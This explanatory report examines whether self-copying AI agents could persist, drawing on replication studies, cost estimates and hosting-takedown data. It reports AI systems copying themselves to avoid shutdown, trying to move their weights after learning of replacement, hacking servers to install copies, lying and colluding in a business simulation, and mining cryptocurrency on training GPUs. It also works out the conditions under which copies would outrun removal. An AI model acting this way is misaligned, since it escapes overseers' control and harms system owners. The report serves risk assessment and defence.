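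Between April 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their own, generally stronger models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. The companies tested the skills separately and published little about the software they put around their models, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks, the software or the models.

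*RepliBench* also tests skills separately. Its results look much less reassuring than the companies' did. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), in 15 of *RepliBench*'s 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Allowing ten tries is generous if each failure risks alerting someone, but reasonable if failure has no consequences.

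The Fudan experiment measured how often copying works once a suitable machine is available. Because the researchers supplied the machine, the result doesn't give b or R. The experiment also stopped after one generation. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, say that no study before theirs had shown a copy attacking another machine and copying itself there.

### Copying that nobody requested

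Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself to another device without being told to. These cases show that unrequested copying can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied self-replication across many models in 2025. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a server cluster and put under operational pressure. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced.

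These attempts took place in situations that the researchers built to provoke them. They mainly help estimate how often a first copy might appear by accident. If each copy can refuse to continue, willingness also affects R, because a refusal ends that line of descent just as a failed installation does. The Palisade tests give some idea of how common refusals are.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues gave an agent a single instruction to break into a target server and install a full copy of the model and its software there. The target ran a web application with one planted weakness, which was undefended and easy to exploit, but the agent had to find it without help. A run succeeded if the new copy of the model answered a query.

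The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The last column below counts those runs as failures.

| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
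| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | – | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

(The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download their weights. The number in each name is its size in billions of parameters.)

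GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124. The researchers used 22 versions of the prompt, and refusals depend heavily on wording, so these rates reflect the mix of prompts as much as the models.

The 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would have held for only one generation, which matters a great deal for R. Claude and GPT models run only on their companies' servers, so an agent using one cannot copy its own weights. In these runs, the agents installed the largest Qwen model instead. The new copy would have had Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

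The open models broke into the target more often than they finished the installation. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs but finished the installation in 19%. Qwen3.5-35B gained control in 36% and never finished. Its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B, gained control in 81% and finished in 13%.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could go on to copy themselves. With the largest Qwen model, 9% of runs succeeded at the second machine and 6% at the third. Each machine had a different weakness, so the lower rates may reflect harder targets rather than a loss of ability from copy to copy. In most of these runs, the researchers' software restarted the new copy before the next step. When the agent had to launch its successor itself, 2 of 32 runs succeeded.

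The study's best-known result is a chain of copies across four countries. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada with one prompt and gave it no further help. It copied itself to a server in the United States, the U.S. copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the chain while the last copy was still working.

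At this model's 33% success rate on the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so the chain shows that continued copying across the internet is possible, but it isn't a typical run. The researchers had also given every server a suitable graphics card and the next target's address in advance.

The success rate determines how many attempts a copy would need, on average, to replace itself. At 33%, R reaches 1 when a copy makes three attempts before somebody removes it. At 19%, it takes about five attempts, and at 6%, about 17. If every attempt took 54 minutes and a new target were always available, three attempts would take less than three hours, and defenders would have to remove copies faster than that to keep R below 1. But a real copy would have to search for servers that were both weakly protected and powerful enough, and the experiment did not measure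 how long that would take.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026 by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, is the only one of these studies in which a population of agents grew freely. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They released one agent on it with the aim of taking over as many machines as possible, left it alone for a week, and repeated this 15 times. The agent used an openly available model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics card.

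On average, the agent copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%. It reached half the network in about five days. In two runs, the copies reached a seventh generation, so the fastest chains of copies averaged about one generation a day.

The 15 runs included 954 attempts on individual machines. The agent correctly identified a weakness in 785 of them, took control in 346 and produced a working copy in 306, which is 32% of all attempts. (The paper gives 44% as the success rate for taking control over all attempts, but 346 is 44% of the 785 attempts that had got past the first stage. Of all attempts, it is 36%.)

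Installation was the easy part here, and 88% of successful break-ins led to a copy. Palisade found the reverse. The difference is probably due to the purpose-built installation tools that the researchers gave their model because it kept making mistakes when installing software. The agents in the Fudan tests worked with general-purpose software. How far an agent gets therefore depends on what its builders supply as well as on its model, so the rates from these studies can't be ranked against one another.

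In the main runs, the copies also didn't have to set up their own model. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics cards, and all the copies sent their queries to a shared pool of processors that the researchers ran. Guan and colleagues tested setting up a model separately, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would for an attacker who began with one suitable computer.

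In this arrangement, most copies would carry only software and text and depend on a model running on a minority of infected machines, so the population would be neither purely weight-carrying nor purely file-only. The machines running the model would matter more to defenders than the rest, though Guan and colleagues designed the system so that losing some of them wouldn't stop the others.

The average number of new copies per agent in the family tree gives no information about R. Each run had one original and 20.4 copies on average, so the figure is 20.4/21.4, or 0.95. It would be just below 1 for any outbreak that started from a single agent and reached 20 machines, because every agent except the first has exactly one parent.

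The growth curve doesn't give a value for b either. When targets are plentiful, growth speeds up as the number of copies rises. This population added roughly three copies a day at first and then slowed down. With only 33 machines, the copies were competing for the same targets almost from the start, and they took the easy ones first. Testing whether growth is ever exponential would require a much larger network.

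Guan and colleagues also added three machines with weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after their model's training had ended. Given published information about those weaknesses, the agent took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is modest evidence that such an agent could take over more hosts as new weaknesses became known.

### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic studied whether replication could work without powerful hardware. They ran several experiments on different parts of the process, but none covered the whole process on real household devices.

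The first experiment tested only the hardware. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 cheap Android television boxes, each with 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model by itself. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. The experiment shows that such boxes can run a fairly capable model, but because the researchers did the splitting themselves, it doesn't show that an agent could have organised them.

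A second experiment tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar equipment. An agent using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded at least once on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to a Mac and a high-end gaming card, but many attempts failed. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports a 45% success rate for agents that started from nothing. When each agent left its code and short notes for the next, the rate rose to between 61% and 84% over six generations. Letting the small model query a stronger one made little difference, because it often failed to identify what to ask.

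The improvement from notes is a small measured example of b rising over time. If a population's success rate rose from 45% to 84% and nothing else changed, its R would nearly double. An outbreak that began with R at 0.6 would then cross the threshold, if it lasted long enough for the notes to accumulate.

The experiment closest to a worm used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. The agent started on one of them and had to find the others, copy files to them and get a model running on each. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole task. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) counts 39 successes and one failure over the five trials.

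Two features of the test make this result much less alarming than 39 out of 40 suggests. The imitation devices required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server and installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. Defenders could have stopped the spread by switching off that server.

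The study's most useful number for R is an estimate, not an experimental result. Zhou and Freeman combined the measured speed of the television boxes with the amount of text an installation requires. According to 爱范儿, they estimate that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model would need about 28 to 51 hours for one installation. This installation time is the main reason they expect a doubling time of days.

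If every installation succeeded and nothing else took any time, a copy would produce another every 28 to 51 hours, and R would fall below 1 if copies lasted less than that on average. The minimum average lifetime rises to 2.6 to 4.7 days at a success rate of 45%, and to 1.4 to 2.5 days at 84%. Finding a device, getting into it and transferring several gigabytes would all lengthen it further. These figures are rough because the success rates come from a test on other hardware, but they are the closest any of the studies comes to a value for b.

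A model that needs many boxes also stops working if one owner unplugs one device, unless the remaining boxes can replace the missing part. A group of 15 loses a box every two days if each stays infected for 30 days on average, and about every seven hours if each lasts 4.3 days. There would also be far fewer working copies than infected devices. 爱范儿 estimates that Kimwolf's peak of more than two million devices could support about 133,000 copies at 15 boxes each, with a combined computing power of only about 40 data-centre graphics cards.

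Zhou and Freeman write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The models that completed the process are too large for household devices, and the smaller ones that fit aren't skilled enough. When Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it a list of three devices to control, it switched on a light that wasn't on the list.

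They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 by extending a trend of 13.7 points a year on a general index of AI capability, and they call this a rough estimate. A small model could reach the same score and still be worse at long sequences of technical steps, where small models were failing. It would also have to carry out those steps at the speed a television box allows, and no experiment has yet tested a small model on such tasks at that speed.

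### Were the targets too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, disputed the Anthropic study. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines had deliberately been left without a login. Kurtzer concluded that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still hadn't demonstrated the claim in its headline. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register.

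Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this in their original post, where they listed the missing login and the separate server as limits of the test. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reported that the researchers had simplified the tests and removed some security steps. The disagreement is mostly about whether such results justify a warning that small models may be months away from replicating. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the milder view that the post was a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

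Kurtzer is right that the test with eight devices involved no hacking. It also wasn't self-replication by the Fudan definition, which requires a copy with the same abilities as the original. Neither objection applies to Palisade's runs with Qwen models, in which the agent broke into the server and copied its own weights. The Toronto agents also had to break in. In nearly all of these experiments, people told the agents to spread. That is a good reason not to treat the results as evidence that agents will start spreading by accident, but it matters little if the worry is that somebody will release one on purpose.

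The objection about weak targets applies more strongly to the other two studies. Palisade used easily exploited weaknesses with no defences around them. Air and colleagues reply that weaknesses of these types regularly turn up in real software. That is true, but it doesn't show that examples this easy are common. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one weakness. Guan and colleagues call this density artificial and say they were testing whether the agent could exploit realistic individual weaknesses, not whether it could find rare ones in a well-protected network.

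R depends on the share of machines that are vulnerable. The Toronto agents needed about three attempts for each copy. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the agents couldn't tell which, they would have needed about 31 attempts, and R would have been a tenth as large. The reduction would be smaller if the agents could recognise a secure machine quickly and move on. Code Red could spread even though only one address in about 12,000 was vulnerable, because it took a fraction of a second to try each one. An AI agent that spends hours on each attempt couldn't spread if vulnerable machines were anywhere near that rare.

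However, there are many weak targets. Kimwolf couldn't have reached two million devices if household equipment were generally well protected. A test without a login may represent some cheap television boxes fairly well, but a company's servers poorly. The tests don't measure what proportion of the devices a copy can reach are both open and able to run its model.

Guan and colleagues showed that an agent can take over machines and use them to take over others. They also argue that their core finding, a "self-sustaining process", holds regardless of the prototype's limits. That amounts to claiming that R is at least 1, which their evidence doesn't establish, because the network had no removals and no secure machines, so the population could not shrink.

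### How long a copy would last

Nobody cleaned a machine, blocked an address or closed an account in any of the spreading experiments. Guan and colleagues describe the victim as a passive observer. They deliberately left out features that would hide their agent or make it harder to remove, and they say the prototype leaves consistent traces that network monitoring could detect. A real attacker might include those features, so the prototype is probably easier to remove than a criminal version would be. However, the test network was far easier to spread through than a real one. These two differences affect R in opposite directions, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

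The Fudan study comes closest to testing survival. Pan and colleagues told some systems to avoid being shut down while they worked, and in some cases they succeeded. Surviving a shutdown command in a prepared test is a much weaker achievement than lasting for weeks against a hosting company or internet provider, which can cut the connection from outside and try again if the first attempt fails.

The agent's slowness gives defenders time to respond, but Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as hardware and models improve. They attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model queries that each target requires. They also say that even basic division of the network into separate parts would have substantially limited the spread, which lowers b even if defenders find none of the copies. For household devices, 爱范儿 reports that Zhou and Freeman expect internet providers to notice transfers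 of several gigabytes and constant traffic between boxes. Zhou and Freeman say defence should aim to push the reproduction number below 1, and they cite the quarantine trial by Çetin and colleagues as evidence that providers could do this.

That trial involved Mirai, which can be removed by restarting the device. A copy of an AI agent might be harder to remove, or it might draw attention sooner by using so much of the device's processor. Guan and colleagues also say that surviving copies could retake machines that owners had cleaned, as Hajime apparently did with devices that had restarted.

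Researchers could measure an agent's epidemic threshold without releasing it. They could repeat the Toronto experiment on a much larger isolated network where most machines are secure, clean a fixed share of the infected machines every day, and raise that share until the agent's population starts to shrink. The share at which this happens would be the threshold for that agent on that network.

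## What does a self-copying AI agent cost to run, and could it earn that?

In the replication experiments, researchers supplied the machines. Outside an experiment, an agent would have to pay for its own, find a sponsor or steal computing power. In November 2026, renting enough hardware for one agent that carries its own model weights cost between about $12 and $900 a day, depending mostly on model size. Public tests give little evidence that agents can earn that much lawfully, though their ability to do paid work improved very quickly during 2026.

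### Why size determines the rent

A computer running a model reads the model's weights again for each token, so it needs to keep them in fast memory attached to the processor to produce text quickly. Reading them from an ordinary disk also works, but is far slower.

Some large models use only part of their weights at each step. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team linked to Alibaba, generated training examples with one such model, the openly available Qwen3-Coder-480B. That model has 480 billion parameters but uses about 35 billion for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need a different 35 billion.

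The table combines the memory that four model sizes need with the median advertised prices for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that holds them | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | one RTX 4090, a gaming card (24 GB) | $12 |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | one H100 (80 GB) | $94 |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | two H200s (141 GB each) | $221 |
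| 480 billion | 960 GB | eight H200s | $885 |

(The sizes assume two bytes per number. Seven H200s would just hold the largest model, but hosting companies usually put eight in a server.)

Developers often store each number in one byte or even half a byte, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. The weights file for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science, or roughly one byte per number. Compression can therefore reduce the rents in the table severalfold.

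Advertised prices also tend to be higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the transaction price 22% below the median advertised rate of $3.53 in the same month. Individual offers vary much more, and Sarı found H200s listed from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

Sometimes no GPUs are available to rent at a reasonable price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes "almost no availability" early in the year. In November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings, although the status of many others was unknown. A growing population of agents would compete with every AI company for these processors, so a shortage would lower b even if the agents had money.

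A file-only agent doesn't need this hardware, but it pays an AI company for every token the model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that an average benchmark task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes at the model's highest effort setting. At that pace, a day of continuous work would cost about $870, almost the same as renting the eight H200s.

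Fable 5.2 is the most expensive of the 73 models in that comparison, and the median model costs a quarter as much per token. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour for another model, MiniMax M2.5. A file-only agent also pays for no tokens while it waits for work, whereas a rented server costs the same busy or idle.

### The break-even condition

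Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its running costs, which include model use, servers, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Their separate condition for a population to persist is that new copies start faster than people remove old ones, which is the R = 1 threshold again.

For an agent on rented machines, the two conditions are connected, because money limits how fast it can copy itself. Suppose that a copy earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and that starting another copy costs K dollars, including its expenses until it begins to earn. The copy saves e − c a day, so it can pay for a new one every K/(e − c) days. The copying rate b is then at most (e − c)/K, and

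R = (e − c)L/K.

A single copy can keep running if its income per unit of time, e, is at least its running cost, c. A population can sustain itself only if e is at least c + K/L, where K is the cost of launching a new copy and L is how long a copy runs before somebody removes it. The extra K/L is needed because each copy has to save enough to launch a successor within that time.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, let a copy cost $100 a day to run and $300 to start.

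| Mean lifetime of a copy | Income it needs per day for R = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $400 |
| 3 days | $200 |
| 10 days | $130 |
| 30 days | $110 |

The sooner a copy is removed, the more it has to earn relative to its running cost. It has to earn four times that cost if it lasts a day, but only a tenth more than that cost if it lasts a month.

R is also very sensitive to prices when the surplus is small. If these copies last 30 days and earn $120 a day, each saves $20 a day and R is 2. A 10% rise in running costs halves the surplus and lowers R to 1, while a 10% fall raises R to 3. Hosting companies' prices differ by much more than 10%.

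Copies of one agent would offer much the same work to the same customers, so each copy would probably earn less as their number grew, although the formula treats income as fixed. Growth would stop once income per copy fell to c + K/L.

Competition could remove the surplus even for the first copy, because anyone can use the same models at similar prices to offer the same service. If competition pushes the price of the work down towards its cost, little remains to pay for new copies. Prices may take a while to fall, and whoever first sells something new can earn a good margin until they do, but a lasting surplus is unlikely.

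None of this limits an agent whose bills somebody else pays. A person could deliberately fund one at a loss, and the number of copies would then depend on that person's budget and willingness to continue.

### Shops and companies run by AI

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses, has produced much of the public evidence on earnings. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

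Even if all of the higher balance were profit, it would be $43 a day, less than half the rent of an H100. That figure mostly reflects the size of the imaginary business, so it's better evidence that models can keep a business going for a year than of how much they could earn. The methods also matter if the earnings have to be lawful. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Opus 5 lied and colluded with competitors to reach its result.

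Real customers have been harder to handle. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI-run shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where journalists persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the store had too few customers and was losing money in September 2026.

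A café in Stockholm is the most favourable case. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong trade two weeks after an agent called Mona took over. But strong trade doesn't guarantee a profit, and Andon Labs had signed the lease and provided the budget.

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a more direct test of whether AI agents can break even. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 in starting money for each business. Andon Labs supplied bank accounts, payment services and web hosting, and allowed no human help.

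All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, which suggests that spending little helped more than trying to sell. A business offering same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. At these rates, the funeral business would have used up its $1,000 in under a week, while Astra's average business would have lasted about five weeks.

However, the test lasted only 77 hours, and many businesses that later succeed would also have lost money in their first three days. The rules probably reduced sales too, because they banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The test is good evidence that current agents don't turn a profit immediately, but weak evidence about what they could do in six months, though an agent on rented machines might not have that long.

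### Freelance work

Agents have improved much faster at completing individual jobs. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives agents the instructions and files for projects that professional freelancers have already completed. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects have an average value of $632.60 and a median of $200.

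When the index was launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic figures in which Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the rate of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If successes were spread evenly across projects of every price, a 15.8% success rate would bring in about $100 per attempt, less than that limit, and a 41.3% rate would bring in about $261. By this estimate, the best agent may have gone from losing money on this work to making a profit within a few months.

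That calculation is crude. The average price depends heavily on a few large projects, and a typical $200 job would bring in only $83 per attempt at the higher rate. The $150 is a limit, not the average cost, and the budget for Fable 5.2 may have been different. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the agent already has a client for the job and that the client will pay the price previously paid to a human.

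The index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise as models become more useful. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could replace a whole profession. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on what they want and persuade them to pay, often after an identity check.

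Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41% of freelance projects in November, but it lost money on all five of its own businesses in November and December. Unless the losses are explained by how short the trial was, getting paid for the work now seems to be harder than doing it.

### Agents told to pay their own way

In early 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Conway, an open-source project for agents that pay their own running costs. TBPN Digest (2026) describes it as an experiment in AI autonomy. Conway's Automaton software tracks the agent's money and stops the agent when the balance reaches zero. Bankless explains that the design's goal is for the agent to survive rather than to finish a task, and finds this somewhat concerning. An agent must break even to keep running, but the software's release isn't evidence that any agent has done so.

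Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese experiment in which researchers gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five reportedly ran out of money, while one, called Sami, was still running after five months.

Spread over 150 days, $600 is $4 a day. Unless Sami cost less than that to run, it must have earned something, and the article describes it as working like a freelancer. But this is a brief secondhand account of one success in six, and $4 a day wouldn't rent even the gaming card in the table above. An agent also has to earn more to reproduce than to stay in business, since a copy that only covers its costs never saves enough to start another.

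Qu and colleagues mention another case, in which an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day in revenue, though this comes from a single report covering only that week. They argue that self-funding agents are a near-term possibility, but acknowledge limited evidence that any agent can support itself for long in realistic conditions. Part of their evidence was the 2.5% freelance result, which newer models have far exceeded. Their criticism that few tests measure revenue and cost together is less outdated, though Andon Labs' latest experiment partly addresses it.

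### When the victim pays

If an agent steals computing power, the victim pays the running cost, c, so the agent doesn't have to budget for it. TeamTNT's cryptojacking, for example, cost its victims roughly $43 per machine.

Unauthorized use of AI models could cost victims far more per copy. At the prices above, one agent using Fable 5.2 continuously at its highest setting would add about $870 a day to the victim's bill, and a hundred would add $87,000. Unauthorized use of eight H200s would cost their owner or tenant a similar amount per copy. Losses this large would be easy to notice, so theft would probably shorten L as well as remove c. Its net effect on R depends on how quickly the account holder or the provider reacts.

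An AI agent has already misused processors without a person telling it to. *Let It Flow* reports that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the servers used to train a model called ROME. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning, and they coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The researchers found that the agent had diverted some of the graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, which slowed training and raised its cost.

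Mining was not part of any task and didn't help the agent complete one. The researchers describe it as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but this doesn't explain why the agent turned to mining in particular. They don't report how much it mined or any attempt to spend the proceeds. The incident is evidence that an agent can start using processors for a purpose nobody gave it, but not that it can support itself, since the researchers were paying for the processors throughout. The owner's ordinary security monitoring detected the activity, which recurred over several training runs before the researchers identified the cause.

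### Are capable models too large to spread?

Watkins objects that the most powerful models need too many resources to copy themselves. This objection covers both moving the file and finding somewhere to run it. In a data centre, moving the file is the smaller problem, since 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit a second. Uploading it from a home connection at 20 megabits a second takes 13 hours, and the owner may notice the slower internet.

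Few computers have enough fast memory to run the largest models, and the owners of those that do tend to keep track of them. A large model could still be copied, but it would have fewer possible hosts, and a copy would probably not last as long on them.

The counterargument is that a model doesn't have to stay large to stay capable, and Palisade's results provide some support for this. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than the older Qwen3.5-122B, although it needs less than a quarter of the memory. The samples were so small that the difference could be due to chance, but the smaller model was not clearly worse. The improvement between two models of the same size is more convincing. One update more than doubled the share of runs in which the 35-billion-parameter version gained full control of its target.

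Both sides may be right, because spreading and earning money require different things. If weakly protected devices stay as they are, the skill needed to take them over stays roughly constant, and small models will eventually have it. Better defences could raise the requirement, but many old devices never receive them. Customers for paid work, though, can choose the best model on the market, so a small model that matches last year's leader still has to compete with this year's, perhaps by charging less.

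Small hardware also limits how much work a copy can do. At the speed Anthropic measured, its 15 television boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which would cost a customer 34 cents at the median price in Artificial Analysis' comparison. Progress in small models therefore makes it easier for agents to fit on stolen devices, but does much less to help agents that have to pay rent earn enough to cover it.

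## How quickly do cloud hosts and AI companies cut off abusers?

Hosting companies can close the account of an agent that rents their machines, but they have often been slow to act on abuse. Customers rented about 14,000 servers through one notorious reseller, and the servers' owners shut down fewer than one in five before the lease ran out. AI companies are better placed to act because they can read every request that reaches their models, but in 2026 OpenAI took nine days, and Anthropic about three months, to discover that agents in their own tests had broken into other organisations' computers.

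### What a hosting company can see

A hosting company knows who pays the bill, how busy the processors are, and how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally look at the files or programs on a customer's server. It also receives complaints from people whose machines a customer has attacked, security companies, and the police. If it decides to act, it can pass the complaint on to the customer, restrict the server's connection, or shut the server down.

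Bills and processor use are good indicators of a hijacked account because the owner's normal pattern suddenly changes. They are much less useful for detecting an account that an agent opened for itself, because it has no earlier pattern and the company expects a rented graphics card to run at full speed day and night. An agent that does harmless paid work may not cause any complaints either.

### The records of a seized host

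In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down the bulletproof host MaxiDed and seized its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) used those records for the first detailed study of such a company from the inside. MaxiDed was a marketplace where merchants resold servers from 394 other hosting companies, most of them ordinary businesses, and it had no network of its own. Most offers listed the kinds of abuse they allowed. A hosting company that received complaints about a server could shut it down before the prepaid lease ended, so the records give a rough removal rate.

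| What the plan allowed | Servers | Median lease | Shut early after complaints | Removal rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 4,831 | 91 days | 16% | 0.19% |
| Streaming, adult content, pirated software | 1,437 | 92 days | 18% | 0.22% |
| File sharing and private connections | 2,834 | 90 days | 23% | 0.29% |
| Spam, phishing, counterfeit medicines | 3,792 | 61 days | 20% | 0.36% |
| Scanning other computers for weaknesses | 558 | 46 days | 15% | 0.36% |
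| Forging the origin of traffic | 804 | 31 days | 19% | 0.69% |

(The last column spreads the early closures over the median lease as a continuous rate.)

At the highest of these rates, a server would last 146 days on average if the customer kept paying. In the earlier example of a population that doubles every three days, the threshold was 23% a day, more than 30 times that rate.

These rates are approximate. The median customer who lost a server early lost only the last three to 28 days of the lease, depending on the category, so closures seem to have come late or to have affected the shorter leases. The categories are also based on what a plan allowed rather than what the customer did with it, so they probably include some customers who did nothing that anyone would complain about. The rate for servers that took part in attacks may have been much higher. Hosting companies may also respond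 faster now than they did before 2018. But only a very large error would bring any of these figures near 23%.

Public lists of malicious addresses were little help. Noroozian and colleagues checked MaxiDed's addresses against several such lists for 2016 to 2018, and no list had flagged more than 14% of them in any year.

MaxiDed made surprisingly little money. It took in $3.4 million in just over seven years and kept about $280,000 of that before paying for staff, offices or equipment. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. It would have kept about $680,000 if a file-sharing service with the same owners had paid its bills to MaxiDed. That service made $4.4 million, so MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers for the service than for its own profits.

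Noroozian and colleagues suggest that with margins that thin, a modest rise in costs could have made the company unsustainable. Pressuring its suppliers would probably have achieved less. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers, but hundreds of others could have replaced them. Supply wasn't scarce either, since many of the servers on offer went unsold.

MaxiDed's customers paid a median of 40% more for a virtual server that allowed abuse, and 54% more for a physical one. In the earlier invented example, a self-funding copy earned $120 a day and cost $100 a day to run. A 40% markup would raise the cost to $140, and the copy would run out of money without anyone removing it. However, MaxiDed's typical servers cost between $25 and $174 a month, whereas one H100 processor costs about $94 a day. MaxiDed's records are therefore better evidence about where a file-only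 agent could run its software than about hosts for a weight-carrying agent.

### Sanctions and seizures

Governments have put more pressure on bulletproof hosts since then. On 19 November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Media Land, three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses, according to Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). The three governments accuse Media Land of helping ransomware gangs.

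Sanctions make it illegal for many companies to deal with a host, but they don't shut down its servers. For example, the November measures covered Hypercore, which the U.S. Treasury described as a front company for Aeza Group, a host already under sanctions. The UK government put Aeza itself on its Russia sanctions list the same day. Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups* reports that officials accused Aeza of rebranding and moving its infrastructure after the earlier restrictions.

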